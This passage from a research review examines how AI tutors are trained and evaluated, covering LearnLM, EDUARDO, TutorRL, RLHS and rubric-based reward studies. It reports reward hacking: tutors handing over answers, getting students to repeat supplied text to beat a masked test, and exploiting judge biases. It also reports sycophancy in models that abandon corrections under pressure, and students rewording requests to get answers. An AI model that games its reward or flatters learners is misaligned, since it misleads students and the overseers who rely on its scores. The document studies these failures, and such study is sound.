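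In May 2025 the LearnLM Team published *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), which set Gemini 2.5 Pro against four other models in a bank of 49 scenarios. Experts playing learners produced 1,333 pairs of conversations, and other experts made 4,306 assessments of them. Leaving out ties, the experts who read the transcripts judged Gemini the better tutor in:

- 81.8 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4o
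- 74.2 per cent with OpenAI's o3
- 71.3 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet
- 61.0 per cent with ChatGPT-4o, the version of GPT-4o then running in the ChatGPT app.

Gemini also scored between 82 and 84 per cent on each of the five principles, higher than any of its rivals.

These margins are weaker evidence for training on teaching principles than those of 2024, though they look more impressive. The arena did not include a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without the teaching data, so its results don't separate the effect of that data from the model's other strengths. *TEAS* (2026), a proposed standard for educational AI, has the same problem. It cites Gemini 3 Pro's score of 2.5 out of 3 for questioning style as proof that model design can produce sound teaching, but that score comes from five questions and doesn't show which part of the model's training was responsible.

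The arena's experts came from outside Google and did not know which model they were judging. But the team that trained the model also provided the scenarios, instructions and rubric, and it based both the training data and the scenarios on what developers of AI tutors said they needed. A test by another group, with other instructions, would better show how far the model's ability extends.

A separate test in the same study measured how often the models accepted right answers and caught wrong ones in maths conversations from Khan Academy, an education charity. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score, 87.4 per cent, but it caught only 80.1 per cent of wrong answers, slightly fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A tutor that doesn't notice that 3x = 29 is wrong cannot guide the pupil to her mistake, however well it has learned to ask questions.

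### Pupils who push for the answer

Some scenarios tested whether a student could talk the tutor out of its instructions. In one, a student who had to discuss the skull in *Hamlet* in class the next day found the play dry, argued with the tutor and kept changing the subject. In classroom scenarios, the tutor was supposed to follow the teacher's instruction whatever the student said. When people were studying on their own, the tutor had some leeway to go along with them.

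LearnLM seems to have kept conversations on topic better than the other models did. The team analysed a sample of 203 explanations that the experts playing learners gave for their choices in 2024. Staying on topic came up in 21 per cent of the explanations that favoured LearnLM and 10 per cent of those that favoured another model.

In the arena, one expert wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro "was absolutely not going to be bullied by me" into giving up the answers. Other models gave in more easily. One declined to write an essay because that would be dishonest, then wrote it when the expert reworded the request. Another gave the homework answers as soon as the expert posing as a student claimed to be short of time.

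Neither study reports how often each tutor gave in, so these comments don't show how reliably the tutors resist. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the summaries in which many of the comments appear, although the team had hidden the models' names from it. The experts were also following a script for a single conversation, whereas a real pupil has weeks to find wording that makes the tutor give in and can share it with classmates.

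Resisting a student's requests for answers is useful only if the tutor also knows when to stop. In 2024, one expert found LearnLM "too reticent to help by giving answers" when the student clearly needed them, and another found it a bit patronising. In the arena, some experts thought Gemini was too strict.

The team itself doubted how far an AI tutor can rely on a teacher's methods. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* argues that asking a student to do most of the reasoning works partly because the student trusts and respects the teacher. Students tend to see their relationship with an AI system as more transactional, so they may be less willing to struggle and quicker to look for a shortcut. If the tutor won't solve 3x + 7 = 22, for example, they can ask a different assistant.

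### Why readers and role-players disagreed

In both evaluations, the experts who read the transcripts were more enthusiastic than those who had played the learners. The role-players in 2024 preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o but had no substantial preference between LearnLM and either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model LearnLM was based on. In the arena, the role-players ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equal for helping them reach their learning goals, but experts who read the same conversations ranked Gemini first.

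A smaller 2024 study on medical topics had a similar result. Eighteen medical students played learners in conversations with LearnLM and Gemini 1.5 Pro and showed no decisive preference, though their average ratings leaned towards LearnLM. Nine physicians who teach then read the conversations and consistently preferred LearnLM, by about 6 per cent when asked which was the better tutor.

The LearnLM Team attributes the disagreement to students often liking help that is not good teaching. One expert wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", and added that it was no good as a tutor. If this explanation is right, the disagreement supports the method, because it would mean that training had moved the model towards what teachers value, even where students would not have rewarded it. Ratings from students alone would have missed most of the improvement.

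Other explanations are less flattering. The readers could see each tutor's instruction and were asked, among other things, which tutor had followed it better. LearnLM's training had rewarded following such instructions, and its advantage was especially clear on that question. Many of the role-players were scripted to want a quick answer or to resist the tutor, so their ratings partly reflect those parts. In the arena, several also complained that Gemini took minutes to reply, a delay that a reader of the transcript would not have noticed.

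The evaluations cannot show which explanation is right, because neither group of experts had to learn anything. *LearnLM* treats the principles behind its rubric as broadly agreed and based on evidence, but says it is "unclear how well the results translate to improvements in learning outcomes".

Even when a teaching principle is sound, a reply that appears to follow it may not be useful. Active learning helps students, for instance, but a tutor can ask a question that the student answers without thinking. The arena study therefore called for randomised trials with students. A later section covers the trials of LearnLM and Gemini.

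### An assistant that teaches when told to

Every tutoring conversation in LearnLM's training data began with an instruction to teach in a particular way, and the models in both evaluations were given such instructions too. The results therefore apply to models told to teach, and provide little evidence about what happens when a pupil types an equation into a general assistant and asks for x.

The team chose this deliberately. In May 2024 it had hoped to embed good teaching in the model through fine-tuning and leave only superficial matters to prompts. By December the model was learning many different ways to teach, and which one it used depended on the instruction. Google likewise describes LearnLM as asking guiding questions instead of giving direct answers "when prompted to teach complex topics".

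Most people who ask a general assistant to fix a spreadsheet formula do not want a lesson. Even among pupils, a fixed teaching style would suit some and frustrate others, as happened when early versions of LearnLM-Tutor asked needless questions. Letting teachers choose the style also keeps one company from deciding how every school should teach.

But the method adds teaching data to Gemini's ordinary training, which still includes conversations in which an assistant simply answers and ratings that favour such answers. Without an instruction to teach, those examples and ratings still shape the reply, so the pull towards (a) and (b) remains.

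A school can instruct an assistant to teach, and a company can do the same in a product made for learning. A pupil doing her homework alone with a general assistant would have to ask it to teach her. If she is tired and only wants to finish the exercise, she has little reason to ask, although she may be the pupil who would gain most from being taught.

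## The case for rewarding what the student can do afterwards

The experts who preferred LearnLM were judging conversations, so a tutor could have pleased them with questions that taught a pupil nothing. Some researchers prefer to base the tutor's reward on tests. They test the student before and after the conversation and train the tutor on the difference. If a pupil who could not solve 5x + 4 = 39 before the lesson can solve it afterwards, the tutor earns the reward, regardless of what an expert would have thought of its questions.

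Training a tutor on what students can do afterwards requires far more tests than pupils could sit. A typical training run for EDUARDO, the tutor that Macina and colleagues presented in 2026, includes about 25,600 conversations, each ending with up to 16 attempts at a test problem. Researchers therefore use language models to simulate the students. This means the tutor is rewarded for whatever helps another model, and it is an open question how much of that would help a pupil.

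### Judging help by its results

Shopping advice is a simpler case of the same idea. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise customers who could not see the products' full specifications. A customer who needs a television with 8K resolution has to ask the chatbot. If she rates it as soon as the conversation ends, she will rate a false "yes" at least as highly as a true one, and probably higher than an honest "none of these".

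Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) delays the customer's rating of the conversation until she has found out whether the television meets her need. The customer is simulated, and a language model also simulates what she buys and what happens as a result. The chatbot's description can't change whether the television meets her need, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes.

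Liang and colleagues then compared the two ways of training with 200 human participants, who chose from fixed questions and read replies prepared in advance. At the end of the conversation, people gave the chatbot trained on immediate ratings 3.74 out of 5 and the one trained with hindsight 3.69. After people learned what they had bought, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. The regret rate, the share of buyers who chose to return the item, was 64 per cent for the first chatbot and 23 per cent for the second.

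The experiment shows that immediate ratings can miss a large difference in how well advice serves people. But even later, a pupil cannot check her own understanding as easily as a shopper can check whether a television has 8K resolution. For tutoring, researchers have therefore replaced the rating with a measure of what the student can do.

### Why the tutored problem makes a poor test

*Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (Scarlatos et al., 2025) was an early version that looked only one turn ahead. According to Adak and colleagues, it combined a score for teaching quality with a student model's estimate of how likely the student's next response was to be correct. The estimate makes the reward depend on the student, but a tutor can raise it by leaving only a trivial step, such as 15 divided by 3. The score for teaching quality has to discourage this.

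Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, moved the test to the end of the conversation. In their system, TutorRL, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters tutors a Llama model with 8 billion through a maths problem. The Llama model then attempts the same problem several times, with the whole conversation still in front of it. Other models judge whether the tutor gave away the solution or was otherwise unhelpful, and any rejection costs the tutor a fixed penalty, λ:

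reward = share of attempts that are correct − λ if a judge rejects the conversation

Suppose λ is 0.5. A tutor that announces the answer gets the student to 100 per cent, but the penalty reduces its reward to 0.5. Careful hints that get the student to 60 per cent earn a reward of 0.6, so hinting is rewarded more. But on a harder problem, where the same hints get the student only to 40 per cent, announcing the answer is rewarded more.

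When the tutor was trained with no penalty for giving away the solution, a conversation with it raised the student's success rate by 36.2 percentage points, compared with 11.3 before training. But the reward also tripled the share of conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution, from 29.3 to 89.5 per cent. A penalty of 0.75 cut that share to 10.6 per cent and the improvement to 25.3 points, and a penalty of 1.5 cut them to 5.4 per cent and 21.2 points. The share did not fall steadily as the penalty rose, since it was higher at 1.0 than at 0.75.

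Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tested a 2.0 Flash version of LearnLM. It gave away the solution in only 0.9 per cent of conversations but raised the student's success by just 4.3 points, and they suggest that it may withhold too much help. That is possible, but copying raises success on this test, so a tutor that prevents copying will look worse than it is, and the small gain doesn't show that the student learned little.

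### How EDUARDO measures a gain

Macina and colleagues changed the test so that announcing the answer would no longer help. The steps are as follows.

1. Each problem has a partner that needs the same method but has different numbers or a different story. For "What is the sum of the prime factors of 85,085?" the partner asks about 34,034. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the partners, and the researchers kept those whose answer it could reproduce when it solved them afresh. This gave 8,671 pairs.
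2. In the pre-test, the simulated student attempts the partner problem 16 times with no help. It got the sum for 34,034 right in 3 of its 16 attempts.
3. The tutor and the student discuss the original problem. The tutor does not have the solution and never sees the partner problem.
4. In the post-test, the student attempts the partner problem another 16 times. It can see its own messages from the conversation, but the word "(hidden)" replaces everything the tutor wrote.
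5. A judge model checks the conversation against two pass-or-fail conditions, which the researchers call gates. Everything the tutor stated must be correct, and the tutor must not have handed over the solution.
6. If the conversation passes both gates, the reward is the student's gain, reduced somewhat if the tutor was long-winded. If it fails either gate, the reward is −0.2 whatever the student gained.

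The student is again a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which are "frozen", meaning they never change. It makes its own mistakes instead of acting out confusion or misconceptions that the researchers gave it, so the tutor has to find out what is going wrong.

For the pupil with 3x + 7 = 22, the post-test would use a problem such as 5x + 4 = 39. If the tutor told her that x = 5, that number is hidden during the post-test, and it is the wrong answer to the new problem anyway. But she can still use an explanation she wrote in her own words, such as that she must take 7 from both sides because the 7 was added.

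The size of the gain depends on how much room the student had to improve. If "pre" and "post" are the shares of correct attempts before and after the conversation, then

gain = (post − pre) / (1 − pre)

A student who goes from 0.40 to 0.55 has improved by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, which is a gain of 0.25. One who goes from 0.80 to 0.85 has the same gain, because 0.05 is a quarter of the remaining 0.20. Physics teachers have long used this measure, the normalised gain, to compare classes that start at different levels. Without it, a tutor would get little reward for teaching students who already did fairly well. If the student gets worse, EDUARDO's reward uses the plain difference between the scores, so a fall from 0.40 to 0.30 counts as −0.10.

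A tutor can get around having its words hidden by asking the student to write them out. During development, Macina and colleagues saw tutors tell the student the answer and then ask for it back. So besides checking the mathematics, the correctness gate rejects a tutor that asks the student to repeat what it has just supplied.

The gate against handing over the solution is also strict. The tutor fails it by naming the key method before the student has tried anything, even inside a question such as "What do you get when you subtract 7 from both sides?" After the student has made an attempt, the tutor may name the method but may not lay out the whole solution and leave the student only the arithmetic.

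### What happened without the gates

Macina and colleagues checked whether the new test makes the gates unnecessary, since a tutor no longer gains by telling the student the answer. They trained a tutor with 4 billion parameters four times, once with the full method and three times with one part missing. All four versions took the same masked test on 494 new problems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not used in the reward, judged the conversations.

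| Version of the 4-billion-parameter tutor | Average gain | Conversations in which it gave away the solution | Judge's score for teaching (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 3.66 |
| Trained without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 2.80 |
| Trained with the original problem as the test | 0.23 | 47% | 2.72 |
| Trained with the tutor's words left visible | 0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 3.18 |

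Without the gates, the tutor gave away the solution about twice as often (61 per cent against 31 per cent), a difference far outside the margin of error. The student gained almost exactly as much, since the difference between 0.25 and 0.23 is well within that margin. Training on the original problem also increased the leakage, even with both gates in place, which supports the argument against TutorRL's test. The 13 per cent in the last row means little, because in 27 per cent of its turns that version used up its allowance on private reasoning and sent the student an empty message, which can't leak anything.

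Macina and colleagues conclude that a reward for learning gain "does not separate teaching from telling". The new test removed the benefit of telling but did not penalize it, and training does not remove a habit that is not penalized. Other models in the study fit this explanation. Before any training as a tutor, Qwen3-14B gave away the solution in 98 per cent of conversations and still produced an average gain of 0.19. After training, it did so in 32 per cent, and the gain was 0.21.

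This is awkward for the position that a tutor should be trained on results and not on anyone's opinion of its teaching. A judge with a rubric, much like the raters in the previous section, stopped much of the telling, and the rubric contains the researchers' view of what counts as too much help. EDUARDO does improve on TutorRL in one practical respect. The student's gain no longer conflicts with the judge's score, so nobody has to tune the penalty for each model, and the same settings worked for tutors of four sizes.

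The result doesn't show that telling is harmless for people, because the student was a language model. If a model copies a line of working from the tutor into its own message, that line is as useful in the post-test as one it worked out itself, because the text is the same. People, however, remember a passage for longer after recalling it than after rereading it, as Soderstrom and Bjork's review showed. The mask makes sure that the student wrote the words, but the student may still have copied the reasoning from the tutor.

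The post-test also comes immediately, and the joystick experiment showed that guided practice can look better right away than it does weeks later. So even if human pupils showed equal gains at the end of a lesson, researchers would want to test them again later before concluding that telling and teaching had worked equally well.

### What the tutor learned to do

The student's average gain was 0.29 with the largest EDUARDO model, which has 27 billion parameters, compared with 0.22 with its untrained base model. This was the highest gain for any tutor in the study, but the comparison favours EDUARDO because it had trained on this student and the others had not. The measure is also coarse, since nearly every competent tutor scored between 0.19 and 0.29. Tutors that gave away the solution in most conversations still scored 0.13 or 0.14, apparently because the student improves somewhat just by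 attempting the problem.

Macina and colleagues therefore looked for evidence about teaching in tests with other students and other judges. One was *MathTutorBench* (2025), a set of tasks for maths tutors with a reward model trained to tell expert teachers' replies from those of novices. The researchers cut 500 conversations between human teachers and simulated students in half and had each tutor write the next reply. The reward model scored the 27-billion-parameter EDUARDO's reply above the human teacher's 89 per cent of the time, against 82 per cent for its base model. The 4-billion-parameter version reached 78 per cent, against 30 per cent for its base model. On a second set of conversations, the largest EDUARDO did slightly worse than its base model.

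The smaller models' improvement is less impressive than it looks. Before this training, the 4-billion-parameter model sent an empty message in 70 per cent of its turns in the training environment because its private reasoning ran too long, so some of what it learned was to finish a reply.

The reward model may also not reflect teachers' preferences well. In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two experienced teachers compare 300 pairs of tutoring conversations, and found that the *MathTutorBench* reward model agreed with them on 50.7 per cent, which is about chance. They were testing a rival reward model of their own, which agreed on 82 per cent, and they applied the *MathTutorBench* model to whole conversations although it was trained on teachers' replies. Still, the model's 89 per cent preference for EDUARDO's replies does not mean that teachers would prefer them as often. Macina,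 Kapur and Sachan also helped to create *MathTutorBench*, so it is not an entirely independent test.

More informative is a count of what the tutor actually does. Zhang, Ross and colleagues, in *When Help is Unhelpful*, sort tutors' actions into types such as explaining, supplying an answer, and asking the student to justify one. Macina and colleagues applied this scheme to the 27-billion-parameter tutor before and after training:

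| Share of the tutor's actions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining or working through the problem together | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers or steps | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Asking guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to explain or justify | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Praise, encouragement and confirmation | 1.7% | 2.0% |

The gates can account for the fall in the first two rows, because they penalise tutors that hand over the solution. But the reward had no term for justification, and a tutor that is not allowed to explain could have used analogies or hints instead. EDUARDO probably turned to questions that make the student write out its reasoning because only the student's own writing is still available in the post-test. In one example, a student had to say which of two sequences was arithmetic. The base model explained that one kept adding 2 while the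 other kept multiplying by 2. EDUARDO asked the student for the key difference between them, and the student gave the same explanation.

Guiding questions deserve less credit. Zhang and colleagues define a guiding question as one that leads the student towards a particular answer without asking the student to justify it independently, and they class it as a way of making a task easier. Guiding questions made up two fifths of EDUARDO's actions after training.

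Meanwhile, the tutor stopped asking the student to work independently, with that action falling to 0.0 per cent. Letting a pupil try the next problem alone prepares her for later ones, but each of EDUARDO's training conversations covers only one problem. Withdrawing help could therefore reduce the tutor's gain on the current problem, and the tutor could never be rewarded for any later benefit. The reward was supposed to favour what students can do by themselves, but it trained out the action that most directly gives them practice at working alone.

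A longer training conversation covering several problems might restore it, but would also make training more expensive and make it harder to work out which of the tutor's messages caused the final result.

### Training compared with prompting

A developer who wants a tutor could skip this training and instruct a good general model to teach. In EDUARDO's test environment, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave away the solution in 5 per cent of conversations and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 7 per cent. The 27-billion-parameter EDUARDO did so in 9 per cent, and the smaller versions in 25 to 32 per cent. Gemini does not show the effect of prompting alone, since Google has added LearnLM's teaching data to it. But the base model of the 27-billion-parameter EDUARDO is also a general model, and it gave away the solution in the same 9 per cent of conversations before training.

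These percentages depend heavily on the instructions and the judge, so figures from the following two studies are not comparable. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found leakage in 29 per cent of conversations with an untrained Qwen2.5-7B, while Macina and colleagues found it in 93 per cent with the same model.

A tutor also has to judge when a pupil needs more help and when she is ready for something harder. *TutorMoments* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI and its partners, introduces a test of that judgement. Experienced maths teachers read transcripts of real online tutoring with American pupils in grades 2 to 7 and marked the moments when the tutor should have made the work more accessible or pushed the pupil to think harder. A language model then takes over as tutor from one of these moments for three messages, while another model plays the pupil.

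The test has three scores, each between 0 and 1. The scaffolding score is the share of moments calling for support in which the tutor gave support without helping too much. The rigour score is the share of moments calling for a challenge in which the tutor provided one without helping too much. The third score is the share of all moments in which the tutor avoided helping too much.

Zhang and colleagues ran seven models through 520 of these moments with two prompts. The plain prompt told the model to use everything it knew about great tutoring. The second described the choice between supporting and challenging a student, which is close to giving the model the marking scheme. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.21 for rigour with the plain prompt and 0.83 with the second, while GPT-5.5 went from 0.05 to 0.53. The human tutors in the transcripts scored 0.18, but the teachers had been looking for moments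 that could have gone better, so their score is not a fair measure of human tutoring.

Macina and colleagues ran EDUARDO and several other models on 100 moments, with a different simulated pupil and a different judge, so the scores below can be compared with one another but not with those of Zhang and colleagues. Each cell shows the score for the plain prompt, then the score for the prompt containing the rubric.

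| Tutor | Scaffolding | Rigour | Avoiding too much help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, EDUARDO's base model | 0.60 / 0.90 | 0.31 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.81 |
| EDUARDO, 27 billion parameters | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.44 / 0.67 | 0.76 / 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.31 / 0.83 | 0.75 / 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.83 / 0.98 | 0.48 / 0.92 | 0.67 / 0.97 |

With the plain prompt, EDUARDO, the trained model, scores best on two of the three measures and second best on rigour. But with the rubric added to its prompt, the base model scores higher on rigour and on avoiding too much help than EDUARDO does with the plain prompt. When every model has the rubric, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash score well above EDUARDO on rigour.

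So training mainly changes what the model does when nobody has told it in detail how to teach. This matters because few pupils or parents would think to write a paragraph about when to challenge a learner. Training also adds a little on top of a good prompt, and it makes the tutor faster. With the plain prompt, EDUARDO wrote about 155 tokens, or pieces of text, of private reasoning before each reply, while its base model wrote about 970. Part of that reduction comes from the reward being lowered for long-windedness. The extra speed is useful in a live lesson, since the best models in the test by Zhang and colleagues took more than ten seconds to reply.

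Adding the rubric hardly changed EDUARDO's mix of actions, although it changed the base model's a great deal. Macina and colleagues take this as a sign that the behaviour is now built into the model. One drawback might be that a teacher who wanted a different style of lesson would find such a tutor harder to steer, and the LearnLM team had made steering its main aim. Even the plain prompt asked the model to act as a tutor, so the experiment doesn't show what EDUARDO would do if a pupil typed in 3x + 7 = 22 with no instruction.

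The scores for rigour are also less reliable than the others. When Zhang and colleagues checked their automatic scoring against teachers' descriptions, Claude Opus 4.8 found 90 per cent of the cases where a tutor made a task easier but only 55 per cent of those where a tutor pushed for harder thinking. The teachers often disagreed about what a tutor should do at a given moment.

### Can a model stand in for a pupil?

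Every part of EDUARDO's reward depends on a simulated student responding to teaching roughly as a pupil would. Most checks of simulators so far concern how they sound, but Adak and colleagues warn that a simulator can sound realistic and still react unrealistically to what a tutor does.

*PEARL* has one of the more careful simulators. It records what the student has mastered, along with five traits such as attention and perseverance, and uses this record to plan each reply. When experts tried to tell its replies from those of real pupils in the same conversations, they were right 61.8 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They were right slightly more often with two older simulators. This is good evidence that the replies look natural, but a reply can look natural even if no real pupil would have understood the tutor's last hint so quickly.

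Chang and colleagues rewarded their tutor using a judge model that scores each conversation on eight qualities, including accuracy, guidance and emotional support. They did not use their simulator to measure learning, so *PEARL* is closer to LearnLM's approach than to EDUARDO's. In blind comparisons of conversations, teachers preferred the trained tutor to its base model about two thirds of the time, but they preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to the trained tutor.

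To make the simulated pupil in *TutorMoments* realistic, Zhang and colleagues gave it a description of the real child's behaviour and the whole original transcript, including the child's later responses. The pupil still tended to learn "unnaturally" well, so they score only what the tutor does and make no claim about what the pupil learned. EDUARDO's reward, however, depends on such a claim about its own simulated student.

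That simulated student is also unusually cooperative. Its instructions say that it will be tested at the end and that it is best to collaborate with the teacher. It does not get bored, ask for the answer because it is getting late, or give up after three questions in a row. A tutor trained with it gets no practice with pupils like those who pushed LearnLM for answers, and has no reason to learn to encourage students. Encouragement stayed at about 2 per cent of EDUARDO's actions. Macina and colleagues acknowledge that language models lack the working memory, emotions and developing misconceptions of human learners.

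They also trained every tutor against the same frozen student, so EDUARDO may have learned to repair the particular weaknesses of one Llama model. Its good scores with a different simulated pupil in *TutorMoments* are evidence against this, though those scores again measure the tutor's behaviour. All the training problems were in mathematics, where a computer can mark the answer. It is much less clear how to run 16 automatic post-tests on a pupil's understanding of a play such as *Hamlet*. The comparison with and without the gates used one training run per version, at the smallest size, so a repeat could change the details, but the gap between 31 and 61 per cent is unlikely to be chance.

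The post-test measures near transfer without the tutor's help, which is much closer to learning than a rating is, but it doesn't measure whether the learning lasts. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had already written that a proper measure would be a delayed test of transfer, which they called a "very delayed signal" to train on. Delaying the test would not help when the student is a frozen model, because it would still have exactly the same text in its context a week later.

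## The case that a new judge leaves the old problem in place

Nobody can flatter a simulated student, but its test score is still only a stand-in for what a pupil learns, and so is an expert's rating. Sceptics expect any stand-in to fail much as users' approval did when OpenAI's April 2025 update taught GPT-4o to flatter. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training makes a model produce more of whatever its judge scores highly.
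2. Expert ratings, rubrics and tests on simulated students are all proxies for learning.
3. With enough training, a model finds replies that score well without serving the aim behind the score.
4. A model trained to teach may therefore learn to look like a good teacher without being one.

Hardly anyone disputes that training pushes a model toward whatever is scored, and the LearnLM team and the developers of EDUARDO both depend on this. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) adds that a model can pick up habits that nobody scored. In a small simulation, the researchers rewarded only the quality of an action, but they set up a second trait that tended to accompany either good actions or bad ones. The trait became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and rarer when it tended to accompany bad ones. If the replies that teachers rate highly also happen to be long, a tutor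 trained on those ratings may become long-winded even though no teacher asked for length.

Developers also accept that their judges are proxies. The LearnLM Team said it was unclear how well its expert ratings translated into learning, and Macina and colleagues call their simulated gain "a weak instrument" for ranking tutors. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) say that rubrics in general are proxies in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

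The step from an imperfect score to a bad result needs more explanation. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Averaging over many replies removes a judge's random errors but not its biases. Suppose a judge gives two extra points to any reply that ends in a question. A useful hint worth 5 still scores 5, while an empty question worth 4 scores 6, so training favours the question. Early in training, a model can usually raise its score by giving better replies. Once the easy improvements run out, exploiting the bias may be the simplest way to gain more points.

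*RubricArmor* (2026) attributes the general idea to two earlier papers. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking as raising an imperfect proxy reward while lowering the true objective. In 2023, Gao and colleagues showed that training too long on one reward model lowers the score from a second, "gold" reward model that represents the true objective.

The conclusion about tutors, that training for pedagogical support produces only an imitation of teaching, has less support. Kasneci and Kasneci cite LearnLM among other work and make a much weaker claim, that such training does not guarantee that a tutor will stand by a correction when a student pushes back.

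### Training on a rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI looked for the gap between score and aim in answers to medical and scientific questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with a separate rubric for each question and another model as the judge. As training went on, the judge marked more and more criteria as met. Three stronger models then used the same rubrics to check whether the answers met these newly credited criteria.

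With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of new credits that all three checkers rejected rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of that improvement by step 450. GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising until the end or very close to it, so a developer watching only those scores would not have known when to stop.

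A better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, made far fewer mistakes. The checkers rejected 15 to 28 per cent of its new credits, and this share did not grow during training. So longer training does not always make the problem worse, at least over the lengths that Mahmoud and colleagues tried.

But the rubric was also incomplete. When strong judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's, even though GPT-OSS-120B had been the judge during training. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

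One common mistake was to give full credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion. A judge of tutoring might do the same. If a criterion required the tutor to ask about the pupil's step and then respond to her explanation, the judge could give full credit to a tutor that only asked. The experiment covered single answers, not lessons, so it can't show how often this would happen in tutoring.

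### Tutors that give way

Judges may find it particularly hard to spot a tutor that kindly lets a mistake stand. Kasneci and Kasneci built a test for this called EduFrameTrap, which has 360 families of questions in six subjects, including mathematics, economics and biology. Each family concerns a misconception that is plainly wrong in an introductory course. One language model wrote the families and another checked them.

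A student states the misconception, the tutor replies, the student pushes back, and the tutor replies again. The student may sound hesitant, neutral or confident, and may push back in any of three ways:

- by defending the mistake with technical language from a more advanced or unsuitable setting
- by appealing to authority, as in "my notes say I'm right"
- by asking for reassurance, as in "please don't tell me I'm wrong".

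Combining each of the 360 families with three levels of confidence and three kinds of pressure gives 3,240 instances. Kasneci and Kasneci set aside 2,268 for the final test and ran them on GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tutor failed if its last reply endorsed the misconception or substantially blurred the correction. It did not fail for being warm or cautious, or for following the class's own conventions.

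| Kind of pressure | GPT-5.2 failed | Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced technical language | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Appeal to authority | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Request for reassurance | 18.1% | 8.9% |

Each model failed in about 14 per cent of conversations overall, though under different kinds of pressure. The student's confidence made little difference, except that Claude gave way to technical language from a hesitant student 27 per cent of the time, about twice as often as with other students. Kasneci and Kasneci scored only the last reply, so these rates don't distinguish a tutor that abandoned a correction from one that never made it.

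Both tutors were general models. The test did not include LearnLM or any other model trained specifically to teach, which Kasneci and Kasneci leave to later work. The tutors' failure rates therefore show a weakness that training on good teaching would have to remove, but they don't show whether such training does remove it.

The scoring is more directly relevant to the sceptics' argument. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also each judged every usable reply. GPT-5.2 flagged 120 of the 4,529 replies as failures, while Claude flagged 634. GPT-5.2 passed all of its own replies, including 322 that ended up counted as failures.

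Kasneci and Kasneci read all 530 replies on which the two judges disagreed and classed 520 as failures. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed, and reversed the verdict on 10. If the judges were wrong about the same share of all the replies they both passed, the true failure rate would be above 20 per cent. However, Kasneci and Kasneci knew what they were looking for, and outside teachers might have taken some of the disputed replies for ordinary tact.

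A developer who used GPT-5.2 as the training judge, with the same instructions, would have rewarded most of these failures, so training could not have taught the tutor to stand firm. If the judge had also rewarded warmth, training might even have taught the tutor to give way more often.

Students can influence a model without disputing its answers. In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) gave five OpenAI models 14,042 multiple-choice questions on subjects from school mathematics to professional law. Some prompts began with a student's guess, phrased as a question about one option or a choice between two.

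GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model, was up to 14.7 percentage points more accurate when the student mentioned the right answer and up to 15 points less accurate when the student mentioned only wrong ones. That is a range of about 30 points, compared with 8 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.1-nano switched to an option the student had mentioned in 18.8 per cent of cases, GPT-4.1 in 6.2 per cent and GPT-4o in 4.4 per cent. GPT-4.1 switched more often than GPT-4o even though it was newer and generally more capable.

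Arvin worries that such a model would help students who already know the answer and mislead those who don't. The worry is reasonable, but the experiment may overstate how much of the effect is flattery. The models had to reply with a single letter, without working anything out, and a guess from someone who has studied the subject is some evidence about the answer. The guesses had the least effect when a model already gave an option a very high or very low probability, which is consistent with the model partly treating them as evidence. None of the five models had been trained as a tutor, and newer models have since replaced them all.

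### A tutor that found the shortcuts

*ClinTutor-R1* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a model whose developers did reward teaching. The model leads a group of medical students through a patient's case by asking questions. The developers trained it first on examples and then by reinforcement learning, and some of their early rewards went wrong.

When the reward depended on the group reaching the correct diagnosis, the tutor learned to announce it early. When the reward favoured friendliness, the tutor sometimes softened or avoided a correction when a student suggested something dangerous. These are the medical versions of (a), the full solution to 3x + 7 = 22, and (b), the praise for 3x = 29, and they appeared even though nobody was training the model on students' approval.

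He and colleagues don't say how often either failure occurred, but they describe how they dealt with both. The final reward combines separate scores for the form of the reply, the tutor's analysis of the students and its clinical accuracy. An open question to the group earns points for form, so the tutor loses some of its reward if it gives away the diagnosis. Any reply that is medically wrong, unsafe or badly formed receives a penalty of 15 points, regardless of its other scores. This penalty applied to 8 to 12 per cent of the tutor's attempts early in training, and later to fewer than 2 per cent.

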